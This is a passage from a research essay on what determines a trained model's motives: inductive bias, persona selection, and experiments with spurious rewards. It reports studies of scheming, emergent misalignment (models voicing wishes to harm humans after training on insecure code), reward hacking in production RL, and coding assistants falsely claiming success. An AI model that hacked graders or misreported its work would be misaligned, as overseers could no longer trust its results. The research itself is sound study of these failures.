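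Suppose the training data cover every input except the one where x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and the right answer for each training input is 0. Two of the functions the neuron can compute fit the data perfectly: "always 0" and "1 only when both inputs are 1". They are equally likely if we count functions, but "always 0" is 13 times as likely if we count weights.

Mingard and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, asked whether real training follows odds of this kind. For a series of standard networks and datasets, they estimated the probability that stochastic gradient descent would arrive at each function that fitted the training data. They compared this with the probability of getting the same function by drawing weights at random and keeping only draws that fit. The two sets of probabilities matched closely. In both, a tiny fraction of functions had most of the probability, and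 these tended to be simple and generalize well. They concluded that gradient descent is not the main source of the bias toward these functions, though it has some smaller effects.

Chiang and colleagues tested the idea more directly in 2023, without using gradient descent. Their "guess and check" procedure draws random weights repeatedly until the network fits the training data. The networks it found also generalized. The method is practical only for very small problems. As *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) points out, a function that answered yes-or-no questions at random would fit n examples with probability 1/2^n, or about one in a million for 20 examples.

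*Neural Redshift* (2024) adds that the result depends on the architecture. Replacing the loss function made no difference, but replacing the ordinary network with one designed to have no preference for simple functions made the effect disappear. Goldstein and colleagues found that bad solutions with low loss exist, but random draws from an ordinary network rarely produce them.

More recent work attributes more of generalization to gradient descent. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorization, in which a network fills in the missing entries of a table. It proves that guess and check generalizes worse as the network gets wider but better as it gets deeper. Belrose and Pope had cited the good performance of wide networks as evidence against the counting argument, and at least in this setting, the architecture alone can't explain that performance.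 *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) finds that the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling generally shrinks as the training data grow. So random sampling seems to be a good first approximation of training only in some settings.

### The arrival of the frequent

Biologists have found a similar effect in evolution, where many genotypes can produce the same form. For example, the order of letters in an RNA molecule determines how it folds, and many sequences fold into the same shape. According to *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, the most common shape for molecules 20 letters long has about ten billion times as many sequences as the rarest.

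Schaper and Louis (2014) found, in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, that the time before a form first appears in an evolving population is roughly inversely proportional to the share of genotypes that produce it. In a population that produces 1,000 mutants each generation, a form that makes up one in 1,000 mutants will appear almost at once, while one that makes up one in ten million will take about 10,000 generations. By then, the common form may have spread through the whole population, even if the rare one would have been fitter.

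This may explain much of what we see in nature. The study of RNA shapes found that randomly chosen sequences predict very well how often different structures occur in living things, without any information about selection. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* makes a similar point about biomorphs, the computer-drawn creatures that Dawkins invented to show what cumulative selection can do.

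The comparison with training has limits. Common behaviors have a head start of this kind in reinforcement learning, which depends on sampling. In gradient descent on a fixed dataset, a function has an advantage if it occupies a large share of the possible weights, and Mingard and colleagues' sampling model leaves out the order of events. Carlsmith treats their results as weak evidence that the path of training doesn't matter, though he guesses that it does.

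The biological case also counts more heavily against empirical adaptationism than a tie does, because in the arrival of the frequent, a common form can beat a rival that selection would have favored. When rivals are tied, selection favors none of them, so the outcome can't go against it.

### From functions to goals

These experiments are hard to extend to the motives of a large language model. Researchers can list the functions a small network might compute and see which one it learned, but nobody can list the weight settings that make a language model a schemer, or reliably recognize a schemer from its weights. Random search doesn't help either, because it would almost never produce a working language model.

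*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) presents a way to estimate such tiny probabilities without drawing the samples. The method starts from a trained network and measures how far its weights can move in different directions before its behavior changes much. The region within those limits shrinks as a language model trains, as one would expect if the model is becoming more complex. In principle, researchers could compare the regions around two models with different motives. But they would need an example of each, and would have to compare behavior in situations where the two motives lead to different actions.

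Networks are biased towards simple functions, but we can't infer from this which goals are simple for them. Most people would probably have called "get the coin" the obvious lesson of CoinRun. Belrose and Pope argue that the known biases count against scheming, partly because networks are biased towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behavior sharply in response to subtle cues. This bias may be an obstacle to scheming, but training can overcome it. The Gemma model that spoke as Alice or Bob learned to switch between answering and refusing when a single letter in the prompt changed, although its developers trained it on examples of that switch.

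Networks' success on new data is also only partly reassuring. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* points out that how well a network generalizes depends on which new cases we use as the test, as well as on the training data. The CoinRun agent generalized very well when the test was reaching the end of unfamiliar levels, but badly when the test was finding the coin. The evidence against memorization makes it likely that an advanced model will behave in some orderly way in new situations, but several orderly ways of behaving may fit its training equally well.

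Belrose and Pope are therefore right that a count of possible goals is not a forecast, but rejecting the count doesn't show that schemers are unlikely. Showing that would take separate evidence about inductive bias, measured on systems with something like goals. CoinRun is closer to that than addition is, and its results are mixed. Its agents learned the wrong goal when nothing in training ruled it out, but mostly learned the right one when the researchers, who knew what the wrong goal was, changed one level in fifty.

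## The view that the starting model matters more than the reward

When different motives earn the same reward, something other than the reward must determine which one the model ends up with. The most serious rival to empirical adaptationism about reinforcement learning is the more ambitious view that the starting model usually determines this even when the rewards differ. On this view, pretraining supplies nearly all of a language model's abilities and most of its character, and later training mainly changes how often each appears. If so, studying the pretrained model would be a better way to predict the finished assistant than studying the reward.

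The formula for training with a penalty gives one reason to take this view seriously. In that formula, reward adds the advantage divided by β to the starting log-odds. If a pretrained model produces one behavior nine times in ten and another once in a billion attempts, their log-odds are about 23 apart. A reward advantage of 0.1 with β at 0.05 adds only 2, which is enough to decide between behaviors that start out about equally likely but not to make up a gap that large. With β at 0.005, however, the same advantage adds 20, so we need experiments to find out whether the starting model or the reward matters more in practice.

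### Selection among characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a detailed version of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and credit the basic idea to earlier writers.

A network that predicts text has to predict what people will write, so it learns to simulate them. To continue a story about a man who secretly wants the job his friend is applying for, it needs some model of what he wants and what he is hiding. Marks and colleagues call the characters a model can simulate "personas", which include real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Developers then train the model on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. According to Marks and colleagues, this post-training "elicits and refines" one persona, whose traits largely explain how the finished product behaves.

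They state the claim in terms of probability. After pretraining, a model has a distribution over the personas that the Assistant might turn out to have, such as a helpful one or a manipulative one. Each training example pairs an input x with an output y and acts as evidence about the Assistant. As a formula,

new weight of a persona ∝ old weight × probability that this persona answers x with y

This is Bayes' rule again, with pretraining as the prior. The Gemma model that spoke as Alice or Bob was a deliberately simple case with two personas. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that post-training only reweights personas. For example, no character in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the model has to learn it later.

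Reward still matters in this account because it can determine which answers the model learns from. But the result also depends on which characters pretraining made available, how common each was, and which of them tend to do what developers reward.

Some of the evidence is behavioral. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model continued with "making paperclips", the usual goal of the runaway AI in stories about AI takeover. Post-training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips. But the researchers' phrase had already implied that the Assistant had a secret goal, so the example shows that the model drew on those stories, but it is poor evidence about the model's own goals.

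A more direct test is to change the starting model. Marks and colleagues report that Tice and colleagues did this in 2026 by altering how often the pretraining text described AI systems behaving badly or well. The finished assistant behaved worse when the text had more descriptions of bad behavior and better when it had more descriptions of good behavior.

Evidence from inside the networks also supports this view. Researchers found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the pretrained versions of those models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. However, Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would find a disproportionate number of the old ones.

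They also compare personas to the bones in vertebrate forelimbs. Evolution adapted one ancestral set of bones for many purposes instead of building each limb from scratch, and they expect gradient descent to reuse personas in the same way. The comparison supports both sides, because the shared bones show how much ancestry matters, but a bat's wing and a whale's flipper do very different jobs that no one could have predicted from the ancestral limb alone.

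How far training can reshape a persona may depend on the amount of training. One commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* argues that heavy reinforcement learning will make the network so unlike a text predictor that the distinction between the network and the Assistant will no longer hold. Marks and colleagues accept that their account could become much less useful as post-training grows. They say it did not seem to become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they call this an intuition and give no measurement.

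### Rewards that carry no information

If the starting model matters more than the reward, a bad reward should sometimes work almost as well as a good one. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report such a case in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with several different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The model scored 49.4 percent before training.

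| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, generally improved little or got worse when the reward was random or wrong.

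Rewarding wrong answers could still favor mostly sound reasoning, because the researchers chose wrong answers that the model itself often gave, and many were close to the right ones. A reward decided by coin toss, however, contains no information about the answer. The training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. When rewards are random, this comparison favors neither correct nor incorrect answers on average. Someone forecasting from the reward alone would have wrongly expected only random changes, and someone who expected the model to stay the same would also have been wrong.

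Shao and colleagues trace the improvement to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can change a probability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with a limit of 20 percent. A word fragment with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 or fall to 0.4 before clipping affects it, so clipping works equally in both directions. A fragment with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so only the lower limit matters. On average, this makes already likely choices more likely. In Frank's general form for learning rules, the average force from reward here is zero, leaving only bias and noise.

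The bias helped Qwen because one of the model's common habits was useful. In 65 percent of its answers, Qwen reasoned partly by writing Python code, which it could not run. It got 60.9 percent of those answers right, compared with 28.0 percent of the others. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code eventually reached 95.6 percent. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training, but the same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably helped, and separate runs got better or worse by chance.

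### Memory, prompts and other explanations

Wu and colleagues think Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, Qwen completed the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 3.8 percent of the time. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model completed any word for word. Random rewards may therefore have brought out answers Qwen had memorized.

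To rule out memorization, they generated arithmetic problems that nobody had published. On these problems, correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding the opposite of accuracy quickly ruined performance. Shao and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition held after their models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

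Some of the gain also came from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the pretrained Qwen model did much better without the standard chat format, and that much of the apparent improvement only brought it up to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar complaint about several studies, including *Spurious Rewards*. They think a model trained with reinforcement learning should at least beat the starting model when the starting model is given a good prompt.

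The critics weaken the claim that reward hardly matters, but they don't show that reward alone predicts the outcome. Memorized answers and sensitivity to prompts are also features of the starting model, so the dispute is largely about which of its features training with random rewards brought out.

Later work has not settled this. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that researchers had observed contamination in Qwen's test problems but not in its reinforcement learning problems. It attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model, since random rewards reinforce fewer wrong answers when the model makes few mistakes. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes instead that spurious rewards switch Qwen from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Spurious Rewards*, in its 2026 version, still emphasizes clipping. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of flawed rewards,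 considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separate the starting model from the reward more cleanly. They used two saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and one from slightly later, after the developers had begun training the model on more selected and task-focused text. They gave both versions the same stored answers with the same random rewards, and repeated the experiment 16 times for each source of answers.

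| Source of the stored answers | Average gain of the earlier version | Average gain of the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The answers and rewards were identical within each row, so they can't explain why the later version gained more. This also counts against the accuracy of the sampled answers as the full explanation. Memorized test answers are unlikely to be the full explanation either, because Mao and colleagues generated the arithmetic problems themselves.

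In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random word fragments but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. In the best of 32 runs on one version of the model, the score on real problems rose from 20.5 percent to 68.5 percent. When they randomized the instruction too, no test score during training exceeded 23 percent. The prompts contained no mathematics to learn from, so training must have made an existing ability easier to use.

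Mao and colleagues call models at this stage "autodidactic", or self-taught, which seems too strong. In their main experiment, one version gained an average of 26.8 points, but most of that gain came from four of its eight runs. Across the twelve versions they tested from this stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three versions had average gains above 10 points.

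In another case, the reward mattered a great deal. The version from the end of pretraining started at 2.5 percent and gained an average of 79.5 points with correct rewards, but only 4.3 with random ones. A much earlier version gained less than one point with either.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Although random rewards can reveal an ability that a model already has, correct rewards might build a new one. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

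With one attempt at each problem, the models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their starting models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. Yue and colleagues found similar results in programming, where a model is unlikely to pass every test by guessing. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a basic mathematics set. The starting model answered 25 of these problems correctly, and for 24 of them it had at least one sound solution.

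Training can raise a model's success rate on single attempts while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a starting model solves one problem in 20 percent of attempts and another in 2 percent, and training changes these rates to 90 percent and zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts per problem, the starting model almost always solves both, while the trained model can solve only one.

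Yue and colleagues conclude that current methods make models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but don't give them new kinds of reasoning. The reason is similar to the toy model's rule that a behavior with zero probability never grows. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that a problem the model never solves in training provides no successful reasoning to reinforce. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions doesn't have this limit, and Yue and colleagues found that it could expand the range of problems a model solves.

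The result is evidence that the starting model limits what reward can select, and that selection is powerful within those limits. Reward made some solutions so common that others almost disappeared. Calling an ability "already present" because it appears once in 256 attempts is a strange standard for most purposes, since a company can't sell a program that works that rarely and a criminal may get only one attempt.

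The distinction also blurs when a task has many steps. If a task needs 20 steps and the starting model gets each right half the time, it will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99 percent, the model will complete the task 82 percent of the time. Training has only made existing steps more reliable, but nobody would have seen the starting model complete the task. Wu and colleagues found something like this with fresh arithmetic problems. After training with correct rewards, Qwen did better than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model, apparently because it had learned to combine single calculations that it already did well. However, 16 attempts is a weaker test than the hundreds that Yue and colleagues allowed.

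Yue and colleagues suggested more training and better exploration as ways to overcome the limit, which they never claimed was permanent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that choosing the order of the training problems can help. It sensibly proposes testing whether the trained model can solve problems that the starting model could not, when both get the same large number of attempts.

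Long reinforcement learning can build abilities from nothing. As Marks and colleagues point out, networks with random starting weights have learned to play chess and Go better than any human without seeing any human games. Board games suit this training because even random play sometimes wins, so reward is available from the start. Random attempts at a difficult proof would not earn that early reward.

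Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence on language models. One study found that models struggle to learn ciphers that are rare in pretraining text. Another found that small pretrained models seemed to acquire real skill at difficult chess puzzles during fine-tuning. The claim that later training always just brings out existing abilities is therefore too strong, although it may describe many short training runs well.

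### What comes along with a rewarded behavior

The starting model may also determine which other traits become more common along with the one developers train. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to complete programs with insecure code without warning the user. In one example, the user is building a medical app, and the answer loads patients' insurance data with a function whose documentation warns against using it on untrusted data. The models then behaved worse in conversations unrelated to code, and some expressed a wish to harm humans or take over the world. This result is known as emergent misalignment.

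*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained on secure code, or on insecure code they presented as educational.

Marks and colleagues' explanation is that a malicious person is more likely than a competent, ethical one to insert a security hole without being asked, so each such training example is evidence that the Assistant is malicious. If the user requests insecure code, writing it is only evidence that the Assistant follows instructions. They also give an odder example, in which training a model to use old-fashioned bird names led it to answer as if it lived in the 19th century and the United States had 38 states.

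A commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* objects that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so if the models had stayed friendly, the theory's supporters could have said that the examples pointed to carelessness. The commenter wants predictions made in advance. Someone defending the post replies that the examples look too blatant for ordinary carelessness, and estimates that about a sixth of them give every user full access to a file for no reason. The commenter answers that real programmers do this too, but concedes that the bird names are harder to explain away.

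A calculation suggests that the dispute depends on whether some careless programmers write insecure code as consistently as malicious ones. Suppose careless programmers are 1,000 times as common as malicious ones in the pretraining text, but a malicious one puts a security hole in 90 percent of programs and a careless one in 30 percent. Each insecure example then triples the odds of malice. After seven examples, malice is the more likely explanation, so with a large training set the rarity of malicious programmers would hardly matter. But if some careless programmers always leave holes, the examples are at least as likely to come from them as from malicious ones, and the starting odds keep favoring carelessness. To predict the result of training, researchers would have to measure how a pretrained model connects insecure code with other traits.

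Betley and colleagues trained on fixed examples, so reward played no part in their experiment. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of models that learned during reinforcement learning to earn reward by exploiting flaws in the grader instead of doing the task. Models that learned to hack rewards in this way also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers told the models during training that the hacks were acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still learned to hack but showed much less of the other misconduct.

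In Sober's terms, there was selection *for* hacking in both cases, because the hack earned the reward whether or not the model had permission. Without permission, there was also selection *of* wider misconduct, much as Sober's toy selected green balls because they happened to be small. Giving permission is like painting the small balls different colors before shaking the toy, so that the small balls still reach the bottom but are no longer all green.

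Someone who knew only which behavior earned reward would have predicted the same result from both versions of the training. To predict the difference, they would also have needed to know that the model associates bad character more strongly with forbidden cheating than with permitted cheating. The model probably learned this from human writing. Marks and colleagues compare inoculation prompting to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

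The technique may look more successful than it is. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. A model trained with permission to cheat might learn to misbehave when a prompt resembles that permission, yet pass tests that use ordinary prompts. Researchers should therefore also test the model with prompts that include the permission and with others that resemble the training prompts.

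### A contest between two forecasts

Most explanations of these experiments came after the results were known. A fairer comparison would have each side predict the results of new training runs. Godfrey-Smith's version of Orzack and Sober's test, which compares models of equal complexity, is easy to adapt to training.

Suppose the trait is whether a coding assistant that failed to finish a task admits it or claims success. Researchers choose six pretrained models and six rewards, then train every combination three times, for 108 runs. They measure the final log-odds of admitting failure on tasks that no model has seen.

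Each forecast gets two predictors:

- The reward forecast uses the average difference in reward between an admission and a false claim, and the share of training tasks on which the two earn different rewards.
- The starting-model forecast uses the log-odds of an admission before reinforcement learning, measured once on the training tasks and once on unfamiliar ones.

The researchers should measure the reward difference on a fixed set of answers that people wrote for the purpose, because answers sampled from the starting models would add information about those models to the reward forecast. They should then fit both forecasts to the 48 runs that combine four of the models with four of the rewards, and test them on the 12 runs that combine the other two models with the other two rewards. The forecast with the smaller average squared error on those 12 runs is the better one.

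A third forecast should use one predictor based on the starting model and one based on the reward. In the toy formula, the starting odds and the reward both affect the result, so this mixed forecast might beat the other two without being more complex. That would be evidence against empirical adaptationism for this trait, but also against the view that the starting model is all we need to know.

The result depends on which models and rewards the researchers choose. Suppose the starting model and the reward make contributions to the log-odds that add up and vary independently. If the starting model's contribution has a standard deviation of 1 across the runs and the reward's has a standard deviation of 3, their variances are 1 and 9, so reward accounts for 90 percent of the variation. With more varied models and more similar rewards, the figures could easily be reversed, even though training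 works the same way. A company that always starts from the same model and experiments with rewards therefore needs a different comparison from a regulator studying companies that use similar rewards but different models.

Nobody seems to have run such a contest, but two existing studies come close. Shao and colleagues trained ten models with the same set of rewards, and Mao and colleagues varied both the reward and the stage of pretraining. Neither study tested two matched forecasts against new runs, and both mostly measured mathematical accuracy.

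Mao and colleagues' results would also count against simple versions of either forecast. Two of their saved versions scored 3.5 percent before training, but with the same correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5 percent and the best run from the other reached 55 percent. A forecast that used only the reward and the starting score would have predicted the same result for both. Forecasts based on the starting model therefore need a better measure than how often a behavior already occurs, such as how quickly it spreads in a short trial run. Correct rewards also added almost 80 points at one stage of pretraining and less than one point at another, so no single percentage can express how much of the result is due to reward. Zhang's warning about causes that act jointly applies here.

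For now, reward seems to matter more than the starting model for behaviors that graders score directly and that the starting model can already produce, if only occasionally. Correct answers to new arithmetic problems are the clearest example. Reward hacking is another, since it persisted whether or not the model had permission.

The starting model seems to matter more than the reward for traits that graders don't score, such as whether a model reasons in code, talks about "our ancestors", or turns hostile after learning to cheat. It can also determine whether reward hacking starts. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama 3.1 8B resisted learning to exploit a flawed grader even after researchers primed it to do so, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

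Neither forecast is reliable for a difficult new ability, because the outcome may depend on whether the model achieves a first success that reward can reinforce. Both sides could also make predictions about hidden motives, but researchers can't yet test those predictions because they have no reliable way to measure which motive a finished model has.
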